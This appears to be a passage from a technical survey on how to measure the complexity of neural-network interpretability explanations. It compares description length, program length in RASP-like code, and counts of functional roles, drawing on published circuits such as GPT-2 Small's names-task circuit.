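In these examples, the parts of the explanation are already chosen. Researchers also use description length to choose the parts, and their choice depends on what they are describing. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) describe a network's activations, treating a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as a two-part code. For each token, the sender transmits which features are active and how strongly. The sender also transmits the dictionary once, so that the receiver can approximately reconstruct the activations from the features. The best SAE is the one with the shortest description among those whose error stays within a set tolerance.

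An upper bound on the length per token is roughly

L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

where L₀ is the number of active features, B is the number of bits for each feature's strength, and D is the number of features in the dictionary. For a published SAE on one layer of GPT-2, with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits for each strength, this gives 1,405 bits. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. The SAE's description is lossy, since it captures only 93 per cent of the variance.

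Researchers usually train SAEs to keep L₀ low because they expect fewer active features to be easier to interpret. Taken to the extreme, this favours a dictionary so wide that every possible activation has its own entry. Only one feature is then active at a time, the sparsest possible result, but the SAE captures no structure. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate a description length of 13,993 bits per token for this case, using sequences of 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257. That figure seems to be a mistake. The index takes about 1,999 bits, and their formula adds 7 to this, giving about 2,006, whereas 13,993 is 1,999 multiplied by 7. If the wide dictionary takes about 2,006 bits, the published SAE still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin, part of which comes from its being lossy.

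The bound also leaves out the dictionary, on the grounds that its size is fixed while the number of bits needed for the activations grows with the data. That is reasonable for a dictionary of fixed size. At 8 bits per number, the GPT-2 dictionary would take about 154 million bits, but using it instead of sending the raw activations would save that many bits after about 39,000 tokens. A lookup table, however, grows with the data. If it has one entry for each of a billion tokens, the index takes only 30 bits per token, far fewer than the SAE's 1,405. Sending the billion entries takes enough bits to rule the table out, so the calculation has to include the dictionary whenever a lookup table is among the candidates.

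Description length can also help to decide when a feature should split. Suppose features A and B are each active on 10 per cent of tokens. An SAE can represent them as two features, or as three: A alone, B alone, and both together. The three-feature version always has fewer active features on average, so sparsity always favours it. The description lengths, computed from the entropy of each feature, depend on how often A and B occur together:

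| A and B together | Two features | Three features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent of tokens (independent) | 0.938 bits | 0.954 bits |
| 8 per cent of tokens (strongly correlated) | 0.938 bits | 0.685 bits |

The extra feature is worth having only when the combination is common enough to deserve its own name, which seems the right result.

Hierarchical features are another case where the sparser code can have the longer description. Suppose half of all tokens concern animals and a quarter concern birds. An ordinary SAE might learn "bird" and "other animal", which gives 0.5 active features per token and takes 1.62 bits. A code that first sends whether the token concerns an animal, and then whether it concerns a bird only if it does, has 0.75 active features per token but takes 1.5 bits.

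Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the approach on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They trained SAEs of different widths to the same reconstruction error and compared their description lengths. Narrow SAEs learned small fragments of digits, and very wide ones learned features close to whole digits from the dataset. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that could appear in several digits. The result is encouraging, but it covers one simple dataset and relies on the researchers' own inspection of the features. They propose description length as a cheaper substitute for human ratings but did not check it against such ratings.

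They also don't think a short description is enough for interpretability, and add a condition called independent additivity. An explanation e of a set of active features z₁, z₂, … is independently additive if

e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

This condition means that someone who understands each feature separately also understands them together. Without it, a reader might have to learn what each combination means, and 25,000 features form about 312 million pairs. An SAE's usual linear decoder meets the condition, as does a tree of features like the one for animals and birds. A nonlinear decoder might compress the activations further, but the condition rules it out. Ayonrinde and colleagues are, in effect, willing to accept a longer description so that people can read it piece by piece.

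### Describing parameters

Activations are the results of a computation, and a short description of them can leave out how the network produced them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe the weights instead. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), splits each weight matrix W into a sum of simple matrices:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

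Each term is a rank-one subcomponent. It measures how far the input points along one direction, V, and outputs a proportional amount of another direction, U.

A separate network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, and it is trained to mark as few as possible as important. It must be possible to remove the rest, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output much. Training includes an adversarial search for the combinations that change the output most. Without this strict test, one could build a lookup table by inventing a separate component for every input and marking it as important only there, which would reproduce all the outputs without revealing anything about the network being explained.

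Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one token. Identifying those 205 by index takes about 2,700 bits. Describing them in full would take at least 2.5 million bits at 8 bits per number, so nearly all of the saving depends on the receiver already having the dictionary of subcomponents.

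Keeping only the subcomponents marked as important also makes the model less accurate, raising its loss from 2.71 to 2.94 nats per token, an increase of about 0.33 bits per token. The decomposition held up only partly against the adversarial search. The ablated model's outputs diverged from the original's by 0.83 nats after 20 search steps and by 25 nats after 160, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents do matter.

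A rank-one matrix is simple, but it can serve several unrelated functions. In a theoretical example that Bushnaq and colleagues cite, eight separate circuits share the same source or target neurons, so their matrices add up to a single rank-one matrix. A penalty on the number of important subcomponents does not favor separating them, because only one of the eight circuits is active at a time. In practice, the team also found some subcomponents that appeared to serve two unrelated functions, depending on the sign of their input.

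They therefore added a penalty on how often each subcomponent is important. If it matters at f tokens in the data, the penalty grows roughly as f log₂ f. The justification comes from bit precision:

1. Storing a subcomponent's numbers with b bits each leaves a rounding error proportional to 2^(−b).
2. The error affects the output only at the f tokens where the subcomponent matters, so the total damage is proportional to f times some power of the error, 2^(−nb).
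3. To keep the damage below a fixed limit, b has to be at least (1/n) log₂ f plus a constant.
4. A description of each token's computation includes those bits every time the subcomponent matters, so the total over the data has a term that grows as f log₂ f.

For example, a subcomponent that matters at 1,024 tokens has a penalty proportional to 1,024 × 10 = 10,240. Splitting it into two subcomponents that each matter at 512 tokens reduces this to 2 × 512 × 9 = 9,216, although the average number of important subcomponents per token stays the same.

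The derivation assumes that every subcomponent is equally sensitive to rounding and that small errors are harmless where a subcomponent isn't important. Bushnaq and colleagues don't rely heavily on the derivation. They say they found the formula largely by trial and error and aren't confident it is the best choice.

They also use description length to group subcomponents from different matrices that work together. For k groups, they minimize

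Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

where sᵢ is the number of tokens at which group i matters and rᵢ is the number of rank-one pieces in it. The log₂ k term is the cost for a receiver who has the whole dictionary and only needs an index. The rᵢ term is the cost for a receiver who wants to understand one input in isolation, and so needs the matrices themselves. The parameter α sets the balance between these two readers. With 10,000 groups and α set to 10, it pays to merge two equally common subcomponents if one matters at least 60 per cent of the time that the other does.

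α depends on who the explanation is for, so description length alone can't determine it. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups because the individual subcomponents were already fairly interpretable. They also explicitly assume, but don't test, that people find causal graphs with longer descriptions harder to understand.

### Describing the computation

A circuit explanation is supposed to describe a computation, which a short list of activations or weights doesn't quite do. Bushnaq and colleagues call the description length of the parameters "merely a proxy" for that of the forward pass, the sequence of operations that turns an input into an output. They add that nobody has a principled, general-purpose measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

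The nesting-depth circuit illustrates the gap. Its four edges and their weights fit in 134 bits, but a reader still has to work out that constant match scores turn an attention head into an average, and that the attention sink turns a graded signal into a yes or no. Both facts follow from the softmax, which the receiver already has as part of the architecture, so the description length doesn't include the work of deriving them. Nonlinear interactions between subcomponents cause the same problem on a larger scale. Writing the algorithm as a program would make such steps explicit, but the length of the description would then depend on the programming language.

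### Short descriptions that nobody can read

A short description can explain very little, and the code that trains a network is the most extreme case. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, whereas the trained network has millions of weights. At 50 characters a line and 8 bits a character, 100 lines take 40,000 bits, while five million weights at 8 bits each take 40 million. For a receiver who has the training data and the random seed, the training code is an extremely short description of the trained network, but it doesn't explain how the network distinguishes a cat from a dog.

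Lillicrap and Kording think understanding requires a compact description. They conclude that researchers should study how networks learn, because the rules of learning are compact and the trained weights may not be. A player can avoid ever losing at tic-tac-toe by following three rules, but nobody has found a comparably short list for Go. They also report that networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, didn't readily compress below about 100,000 parameters, and that even the compressed versions weren't readable. They leave open the possibility of an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks. Gao and colleagues' circuits arguably provide a small part of such a language, for a few very simple behaviours.

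Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise the same objection using a zip file instead of a neural network. Compression removes repetition that often helps readers, who must then reconstruct what is missing. Gauderis and colleagues base their account of interpretability entirely on description length, but they concede that standard complexity measures assume unlimited computing power and so model people poorly.

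The evidence in favour of short descriptions is mostly about generalization. DeMoss and colleagues tracked the compressed size of small networks as they learned modular arithmetic. The size rose while the networks memorized their training examples and fell when they began to get new examples right. Networks trained without regularization, which discourages complicated solutions, never learned to generalize and stayed complex. A short description therefore seems to be a sign that a network has found a general rule. They didn't test whether a person could read the rule off the compressed weights.

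Defenders of description length can exclude zip files and training code by restricting what counts as an explanation. Independent additivity does this for activations, and the rank-one constraint does it for weights. In online discussions of SAEs, sceptics have asked exactly which explanations are permitted. If any program that roughly reproduces the network and its data is allowed, SAEs are unlikely to be nearly as short as the shortest one. If only graphs of linear maps are allowed, counting their parameters measures the network but not what it does on the data. The sceptics thought it more promising to count the edges of an arithmetic circuit that imitates the network on the data, but they doubted that an SAE would have fewer edges than even the original network.

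The defenders answered that one should describe the network and the data together, by listing which parts are active on each input. They accepted that an SAE describes the network alone at greater length than a list of neurons does, and that it is purely mathematical until someone works out what the features mean. This did not resolve the sceptics' main worry, that description length depends largely on which parts are permitted, because the defenders had no formal definition of a permitted part. That gap may matter little when comparing two explanations written in the same parts, but it matters a great deal for the claim that one kind of part gives shorter explanations than another.

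Another reply to the objection is that an explanation should compress the network's computation rather than its weights. Critics have complained that a shorter blueprint of one particular car wouldn't tell them how a combustion engine works. In response, some researchers compare the weights to a program's source code, which can be short and still take very long to follow. They argue for compressing the full record of every operation the network carries out on every training input. By that standard, the training code compresses nothing, because someone who has it must still train the network and then run it on each input. The string-closing explanation saves a lot of work, because a reader can predict the closing quote without multiplying any matrices. Compact proofs provide a way to measure this saving. A related proposal, surprise accounting, adds how surprising an explanation is to how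 surprising the behaviour remains once one accepts the explanation.

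## The length of the algorithm written as a program

Another way to measure an explanation is to write the circuit's algorithm as human-readable code and count the code's lines, its tokens (names, numbers and symbols) or the nodes of its syntax tree. The syntax tree has one node for each operation and each input.

### RASP and the two example circuits

Most of this work uses RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021. As *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) explains, a RASP program starts with the tokens of the input and their positions. Its main operations mirror the parts of a transformer:

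- `select` compares pairs of positions and marks those that match, as an attention head does with queries and keys.
- `aggregate` averages a value over the selected positions, as the head does with its values.
- An element-wise operation applies a function at each position separately, as an MLP block does.

In the original RASP, `select` marks each pair of positions as matching or not. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) uses a dialect called D-RASP, in which `select` gives each pair a numerical score and `aggregate` applies a softmax to the scores. These changes make the language similar enough to a real transformer for direct translation. D-RASP also has `project`, which turns a result into scores for the next token.

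In similar pseudocode, with `map` for an element-wise operation, the string-closing circuit looks like this:

```
is_quote   = map(token, opening_quote)     # 1 on (" and (', otherwise 0
quote_kind = map(token, double_or_single)  # +1 on (", -1 on (', otherwise 0
match      = select(key=is_quote)
found      = aggregate(match, value=quote_kind)
output     = project(found)                # positive favours ", negative '
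```

The program has five lines and five operations. Its syntax tree has seven nodes, because `token` appears twice as an input. Nesting everything in a single line would change the line count but not the tree.

The nesting-depth circuit takes four lines:

```
is_open = map(token, open_bracket)
density = aggregate(everything, value=is_open)
nested  = map(density, above_threshold)
output  = project(nested)
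```

By this measure it is slightly simpler than string closing, as it was by edge count. Both programs omit some detail. For example, the string program omits that the match scores have to be large for the softmax to put nearly all its weight on one token. A score of 10 on the quote and 0 on each of 99 other tokens gives the quote 99.6 per cent of the weight.

### Extracting programs from trained networks

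A program written by hand depends on who writes it, so several teams have tried to automate the translation. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao et al., 2024) extracts Python code from recurrent neural networks (RNNs), an older architecture that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a hidden state. Its method, MIPS, searches for a very small RNN that does the task perfectly, simplifies its weights and sorts its hidden states into clusters. It then labels the clusters with integers or bits and searches for simple formulas that give the next state and the output.

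For binary addition, the hidden states form four clusters, one for each combination of the current answer digit and the carry bit. There are 24 ways to assign the four combinations to the clusters. MIPS tries them all and keeps the one that gives the shortest program, which is ordinary addition with carrying.

MIPS produced a fully accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which was given only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't. The 62 tasks were a favourable sample, since Michaud and colleagues had discarded any task that their RNNs couldn't learn perfectly. MIPS tended to fail when the hidden states were noisy or held a continuous quantity.

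Their results also show why it matters whether length is counted in lines or tokens. They extracted two programs for adding up the last five numbers, one with the weights simplified first and one without. Both programs use six lines to update five variables and compute the output. In the simplified version, each variable passes its value to the next, and the output is their sum. The other version has lines like `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. Those six lines contain 27 tokens in the simplified program and 53 in the other.

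Transformers are harder to translate because their vectors mix many quantities together. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by designing a transformer that is easier to translate. Its residual stream is a list of separate numbers, each attention head learns to copy one earlier value, and each small MLP usually combines two numbers. The extracted programs had an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of 24 integer tasks, though the team had excluded tasks whose rules their formulas couldn't express.

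Their program for adding the last two numbers has 17 lines, including comments. Two heads copy the same number and the code describes both, although one has a weight of only 0.01 in the output. Algebraic simplification reduces the program to

y_t = x_t + x_{t−1}

Zhang and colleagues found that spare heads and MLPs generally made the programs longer but not much more accurate. The length of unsimplified code therefore partly measures redundancy in the network.

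Huang and colleagues worked with small GPT-2-style transformers. Their method first translates the whole network into D-RASP, with a separate variable for each path that information can take through the attention heads. The translation is exact if layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream, can be replaced by a linear function. The resulting program is enormous because the number of paths multiplies with every layer. The method then prunes lines that don't affect the output and, where possible, replaces learned matrices and functions with named ones from a library. It counts as successful if the final program gives the same answers as the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs.

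The models were trained on short inputs and tested on inputs up to three times as long. The method worked for all eight algorithmic tasks on which some model could handle the longer inputs, and for none of the other three. It also worked for 9 of 14 simple formal languages on which the models generalized to longer inputs, and failed on three where they didn't.

For finding the most frequent character in a string, the program for a one-layer model had 56 lines before pruning, and the one for a four-layer model had 16,201,616. Pruning reduced both to the same three lines, which compute each character's share of the string, use those shares as scores and convert the scores to probabilities.

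This suggests that program length is less sensitive than edge counts to how a network lays out its computation. Huang and colleagues tested this by training ten models per task from different random seeds. On the most-frequent-character task, the ten models had seven different pruned graphs but only one program. Four of the eight algorithmic tasks had fewer distinct programs than distinct graphs. The code doesn't specify which layer or head performs an operation, so moving the operation to another layer or head leaves the program unchanged. The sorting models showed the reverse pattern, with one graph but two programs.

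A program also covers inputs of different lengths. To copy a string with no repeated tokens, a model can find where the current token appeared earlier and copy the token after it. The match could be at any earlier position, so a graph with separate nodes for each position would need edges from all of those positions. The program needs only one `select` and one `aggregate` for the lookup.

Even so, a single line can be complex. In the sorting program, one line selects numbers slightly larger than the current one, using a learned matrix that nothing in the library could replace. With 150 possible numbers, the matrix has at least 22,500 entries. A line that selects equal tokens also counts as one line, but a reader can understand it at once.

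Work on language models has so far covered individual parts of a model. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o to write Python functions that predict where each attention head attends in GPT-2 Small and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The programs predicted the attention of some heads poorly. They also describe only where a head attends, so they would leave out the copying of the quote type, which is half of the string-closing mechanism.

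### The choice of library

Sorting a list in a basic language takes about five lines: two nested loops, a comparison, a swap and a return statement. It takes one line if the language has a built-in `sort`. The length of a program therefore measures how much the algorithm adds to what the reader already knows.

The choice of library can also change which of two programs is shorter. If the library includes `fetch(f, g)`, which finds the token where f is 1 and copies the value of g from it, the first four lines of the string-closing program become `found = fetch(opening_quote, double_or_single)`. If it instead includes `fraction(f)`, which gives the share of tokens where f is 1, that function replaces the first two lines of the nesting-depth program.

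| Library | Lines for string closing | Lines for nesting depth |
|---|---|---|
| Basic operations only | 5 | 4 |
| With `fetch` | 2 | 4 |
| With `fraction` | 5 | 3 |

Either library is defensible. Even if the program's length included the library's definitions, as with a shared dictionary of roles, someone would still have to choose the basic operations used to write them.

The operations available to the network matter too. To find the larger of the last two numbers, Zhang and colleagues' model usually computed

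max(x_t, x_{t−1}) = x_{t−1} + ReLU(x_t − x_{t−1})

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When the researchers removed the MLPs, the trained model instead used an attention head that copied the largest recent value. In a language with `max` built in, both would be one short line, although the two networks do different things.

### From a program to a network

*Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2026) formally links the length of a program to the description length of a network. The paper defines a small programming language with assignments, loops, simple conditions, arithmetic and comparisons. The length L of a program is its number of statements, excluding those that declare inputs and variables.

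Given a program and a limit N, they construct a network that gives the same output for all whole-number inputs from 1 to N. The network's description length is at most

O(L³ V² ln B)

where V is the number of variables and B is the largest value that any variable reaches on those inputs. Doubling the number of statements multiplies this bound by eight, and doubling the number of variables multiplies it by four. Squaring the largest value only doubles it. The code for the network's weights can store a repeated string of bits once, with the number of repetitions, so a network with many identical layers can still have a short description.

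The result also helps explain why simple networks generalize. Relatively few networks have short descriptions, so one that fits many examples is unlikely to do so by luck. If a short program generated the examples, the shortest network that fits them will therefore probably be right on new inputs too. For testing whether a number up to N is prime, the shortest network's error rate after n examples is of order (ln N)/n.

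For circuit explanations, the converse would be more useful: that a network with a short description has a short, readable program. Chatterjee and Sudijono's theorem doesn't show this, because it constructs a network from a given program, and a trained network may reach the same answers in another way. Any network can be written as a program that stores its compressed weights and runs them. This program is only a constant longer than the network's description, but it is no easier to read than the weights. Splitting the computation into meaningful steps can make the program much longer, as in Huang and colleagues' 16-million-line translation, and there is no guarantee that most of the lines can be pruned.

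The size of a network also doesn't reliably indicate the length of its program. Sun and Toneva note that transformers compiled from RASP with Tracr often have more layers than they need. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) describes an attempt to recover RASP programs from compiled transformers, using randomly generated programs. Success wouldn't show that programs can be recovered from ordinarily trained networks, because their weights look different from those of compiled networks.

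### Checking the program and charging for its errors

A short program for a task may be a bad explanation of a network that does the task. For nested lists, the obvious program subtracts the number of closing brackets from the number of opening brackets. Unlike Gao and colleagues' density-based circuit, this program gets long lists right, so it is a worse explanation of the network even though it does the task better.

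One of Huang and colleagues' models also averages over brackets, but avoids this failure. It checks whether brackets nest correctly to a depth of at most four, and its program has four lines. It allows another open bracket only if

(open − closed)/n < 4/n

where n is the number of tokens so far. The 1/n comes from a marker that appears once, at the start of the input, so its share of the tokens reveals the length. This small difference determines whether the model can handle long inputs, yet it hardly affects the length of the program.

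Programs therefore need testing against the network, and agreement on a sample may not be enough. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a stricter method, which fits a small network to a restricted version of the behaviour, writes a program for it, and uses a solver to search a bounded domain for any input where the network and program disagree. A program for closing quotes matched every example in the dataset, but the solver found an input where the network chose a single quote and the program chose a double one. A program for brackets matched the network on the whole domain. Even then, the paper doesn't claim that the original model's attention carries out the program, or that the program is correct outside the domain.

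When a program is only partly right, the bits needed to correct its errors should count towards its length, as in a two-part code. Suppose the network answers yes or no on 1,000 inputs. A program that matches 90 per cent of the answers needs about 469 bits of corrections, and one that matches 99 per cent needs about 81. If a line has ten tokens of 6 bits each, the more accurate program has the shorter total as long as it needs no more than six extra lines. A fixed 90 per cent threshold would select the shorter program even if one more line removed all its errors.

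Some networks may have no short program. Huang and colleagues examined six models that were nearly perfect on inputs of the length they had trained on but failed on longer ones. When they required the programs to match the models only on the training lengths, the method worked for three of the six but still failed for the other three, despite those models' accuracy at those lengths. They also think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program, since its training data is so varied, though it might contain short programs for particular tasks.

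## The number of distinct functional roles

A program states each operation once, however many attention heads carry it out. Researchers can get some of the same benefit without writing a program if they group a circuit's nodes by function and count the groups.

The best-known example is the GPT-2 Small circuit for the names task, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a simple algorithm lists the names, discards any that appear twice, and outputs the one left over. Wang and colleagues traced most of the model's behaviour to 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

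| Class | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and record its position |
| Induction | 4 | Record the same position by another route, using the previous-token heads' output |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | At the final token, steer the name movers away from "John" |
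| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their scores |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers are ablated |

Three of the 26 heads are borderline members, with blurrier attention patterns than the rest of their class. The explanation also leaves out the MLP blocks, although the model can't do the task when all the blocks after the first layer are ablated. The network may therefore use more than the seven roles in the explanation.

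Role counts and node counts can rank circuits differently. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) collects six published circuits. The largest, which tracks which object is in which box in LLaMA-7B, has 64 heads but only four roles. A circuit for the names task in Pythia-160M, another small language model, has 14 heads and seven roles.

The string-closing and nesting-depth circuits each have three functional roles. The string-closing circuit detects a quote, classifies it and carries the result to the final token. The nesting-depth circuit detects open brackets, averages them and applies a threshold.

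### When two nodes have the same role

To count roles exactly, one needs a rule for when two nodes match. A reasonable rule compares three things: what the nodes respond to, what they write, and how the model's output changes when someone intervenes on them. Choose a distance for each and a tolerance ε. A role partition then divides the nodes into cells such that any two nodes u and v in the same cell satisfy

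d_in(u, v) ≤ ε, d_out(u, v) ≤ ε, d_effect(u, v) ≤ ε

The role count is the smallest number of cells that any such partition can have.

If the tolerance ε were zero, almost every node in a trained network would have its own role, so the count depends on the tolerance. There may also be more than one best partition. Suppose nodes A and B differ by 0.15 on every measure, as do B and C, while A and C differ by 0.3. With a tolerance of 0.2, B can share a cell with either A or C, but all three can't share one. The count is two either way, but two researchers could correctly group the nodes differently.

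Network analysis has a strict and a loose definition of nodes that occupy the same position. Structurally equivalent nodes have exactly the same neighbours, with edges in the same directions. Regularly equivalent nodes only need neighbours of the same classes, so two teachers with different pupils are regularly but not structurally equivalent. Consider a network with two parallel paths:

- input → A₁ → B₁ → output
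- input → A₂ → B₂ → output

The four middle nodes form four structural classes, because A₁ and A₂ feed different nodes, but only two regular classes, the As and the Bs. The regular definition, which is looser, is closer to what a reader has to learn, since the second path repeats the first.

Both definitions depend only on wiring, which isn't enough to identify functional roles in circuits. In an unpruned transformer, all the heads in a layer read from the same earlier layers and write to the same later ones, so GPT-2 Small's 144 heads fall into 12 structural classes, one per layer. Pruning only partly solves this problem. In the string-closing circuit, the quote detector and the quote-type classifier read the same token and feed the same head, so they are structurally equivalent if that head is treated as one node, even though one determines where the head attends and the other determines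 what it copies.

Causal abstraction, the theory Sun and Toneva build on, also partitions nodes, but it does so to relate the network to a simpler algorithm. Each cell corresponds to one variable in that algorithm, and a fixed function translates the joint activity of the cell's nodes into the variable's value. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

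Nodes in the same cell of a causal abstraction can behave differently. For example, three neurons that store a number from 0 to 7 in binary make up one variable, although they respond to different numbers. Different cells can also share a role, as the ten carry variables might in a circuit that adds ten-digit binary numbers. The number of cells is therefore the number of quantities the algorithm tracks, which can differ from the number of roles, or kinds of operation, it uses.

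Haklay and colleagues provide a practical test of whether two heads have matching effects. They swap the weights that determine where the heads attend (query and key), and separately the weights that determine what they copy (value and output). The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

d(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_QK + √JSD_OV)

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much each swap changes the model's next-token probabilities. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should change little.

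They then score a grouping by its silhouette. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its class and b its average distance to the nearest other class. The head's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), and the silhouette is the average over all heads. It ranges from −1 to 1.

The published classes for the names task in GPT-2 Small score 0.21, compared with −0.28 for random groups. Those for four other circuits score between 0.02 and 0.17. The classes therefore reflect real similarities, but they are not sharply separated. A head that scores 0.21 is only about a fifth closer to its own class than to the next closest class. Some of this weak separation could come from the test itself, since a head's weights may work badly in another layer even when its role is the same.

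### The effective number of roles

Seven roles could mean seven classes of similar size, or one large class and six single heads. The effective number of roles distinguishes these cases. If class i contains a share pᵢ of the nodes, it is

K_eff = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

which is the exponential of the entropy of the class sizes. If the classes are equally large, this is the same as the plain count. For the sizes in the names circuit (3, 2, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 8), the entropy is 1.83 and the effective number is about 6.2. If 20 of the 26 heads were in one class and the other six each had their own, it would be about 2.6.

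The base-2 logarithm of the effective number, here 2.64, is the average number of bits needed to specify a head's role.

The effective number of roles is less suitable than the plain count as a measure of how complicated the explanation is. If GPT-2 Small had 16 backup heads instead of eight, the effective number would fall from 6.2 to 5.1, although the plain count would stay the same and a reader would still have seven roles to learn. The effective number is more useful as a supplement to the plain count, because a large gap between the two shows that some roles belong to very few nodes.

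### Assigning roles automatically

A role count is of little use if every researcher gets a different one. Several recent systems assign roles automatically, and their results suggest that groups can be meaningful even when their number is uncertain.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, describe each neuron by two profiles. One records how much each input token contributes to the neuron's activity, and the other records how much the neuron contributes to each candidate output. If two neurons' input profiles have similarity a and their output profiles have similarity b, the combined similarity on that prompt is

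2ab / (a + b)

with negative similarities set to zero. Two values of 0.9 give 0.9, but 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. This keeps apart neurons that respond to the same words but affect the output differently.

ADAG then averages these similarities over prompts and clusters the neurons. The researchers choose the number of clusters by hand, and used 64 for questions about state capitals and 20 for prompts that sometimes lead Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous advice about pills. On the capitals data, the silhouette score (here based on the profiles) was 0.07 with 16 clusters and 0.19 with 64, so the clusters overlapped heavily in both cases. Some clusters still had a clear effect on the model's answers. Silencing one cluster of 13 neurons raised the share of harmful answers about the pills from 28 to 88 per cent.

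Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, use fixed rules instead. They run each learned feature in a graph on a few extra prompts about related concepts, then assign it one of four general roles:

- It detects one particular word.
- It detects a family of related words.
- It responds diffusely to a relation or context.
- It promotes a particular output.

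Changing any of the main thresholds by 10 per cent moved at most 1.5 per cent of features to a different role. The choice of four roles is harder to defend, because when Birardi and Paulo clustered about 8,000 features without the rules, three methods for choosing the number of clusters gave 8, 10 and 13.

Birardi and Paulo measured how well the rules agreed with automatic clustering using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The rules scored 0.51 against four clusters and 0.62 against about ten. On individual datasets, the score against four clusters ranged from 0.24 to 0.60. They conclude that their roles are a deliberately coarse version of a finer structure.

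One method groups features that have the same role and name, such as "Texas". For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it sorted 458 features into eight groups, while a published human analysis had 21 features in five. Birardi and Paulo tested both groupings by suppressing another state's features, amplifying those for Texas, and checking whether the model answered "Austin". This worked for 40 of 49 states with the automatic groups and 38 with the human ones. It worked for none when they shuffled the labels on the human-picked features. The labels therefore matter, but the test can't determine whether there are five groups or eight.

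People and language models can produce fairly similar role counts. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, compared groupings of 15 graphs. People made 6.6 groups on average, while a language model working from feature descriptions made 7.1 when shown the 50 most influential features and 8.3 when shown all of them. Between these two settings, the number of features it placed in groups rose from 27 to 208, so the role count depended far less on the cut-off than the node count did.

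Part of this stability comes from the procedure, which forms groups from the top 50 features, with instructions for the model to add new groups only rarely. Without a final step that merges and removes groups, the average was 11.1 groups. The method also gave labels too coarse to capture the known structure of arithmetic circuits.

Haklay and colleagues had a language-model agent run experiments on each head before grouping the heads. On the names circuit in GPT-2 Small, the agent's groupings had an average silhouette of 0.03, compared with 0.21 for the published classes, and the groupings varied considerably between runs. The underlying model could reproduce the published circuit from memory, so agreement with the published classes would be weak evidence that the method works.

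Some disagreements point to problems with the published labels. In 150 text samples, one head labelled "previous-token" in Pythia-160M gave the previous token the most attention only 42 per cent of the time.

Sun and Toneva avoid describing roles altogether and ask whether two networks share an interpretation. They make variants of each network by altering parts outside its circuit. They then test whether a network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If its own variant is at least as close in s of 2n comparisons, the networks' congruity is

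1 − |s/n − 1|

If the network's own variant is always closer, s is 2n and the congruity is 0. If it is closer only half the time, the variants are no easier to tell apart than the two networks, and the congruity is 1.

Four of the six algorithms for checking permutations sort the numbers, and two count them. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On the names task, it was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two. Yet Haklay and colleagues list six roles in GPT-2 Small (without the backup heads) and seven in Pythia-160M. Similar role counts therefore don't show that two networks work in the same way. Networks that share an interpretation should have the same role count, which would be a useful check on any automatic method.

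### Roles that are hard to count

Defensible changes to the grouping give quite different counts for the names circuit.

| Grouping | Heads | Roles | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published classes | 26 | 7 | 6.2 |
| Backup heads left out | 18 | 6 | 5.8 |
| Backup heads split by behaviour | 26 | 10 | 9.1 |
| Induction and duplicate-token heads merged | 26 | 6 | 5.2 |
| Simpler baseline circuit | 13 | 5 | 4.8 |

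Roles are hardest to count among the backup heads. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over. They kept eight of these heads, using an effect-size cut-off they call arbitrary. In the intact model, four of the eight behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and the other two each do something different. Whether the eight heads have one role or four, or share a role with the name movers, depends on which interventions the definition of a role includes.

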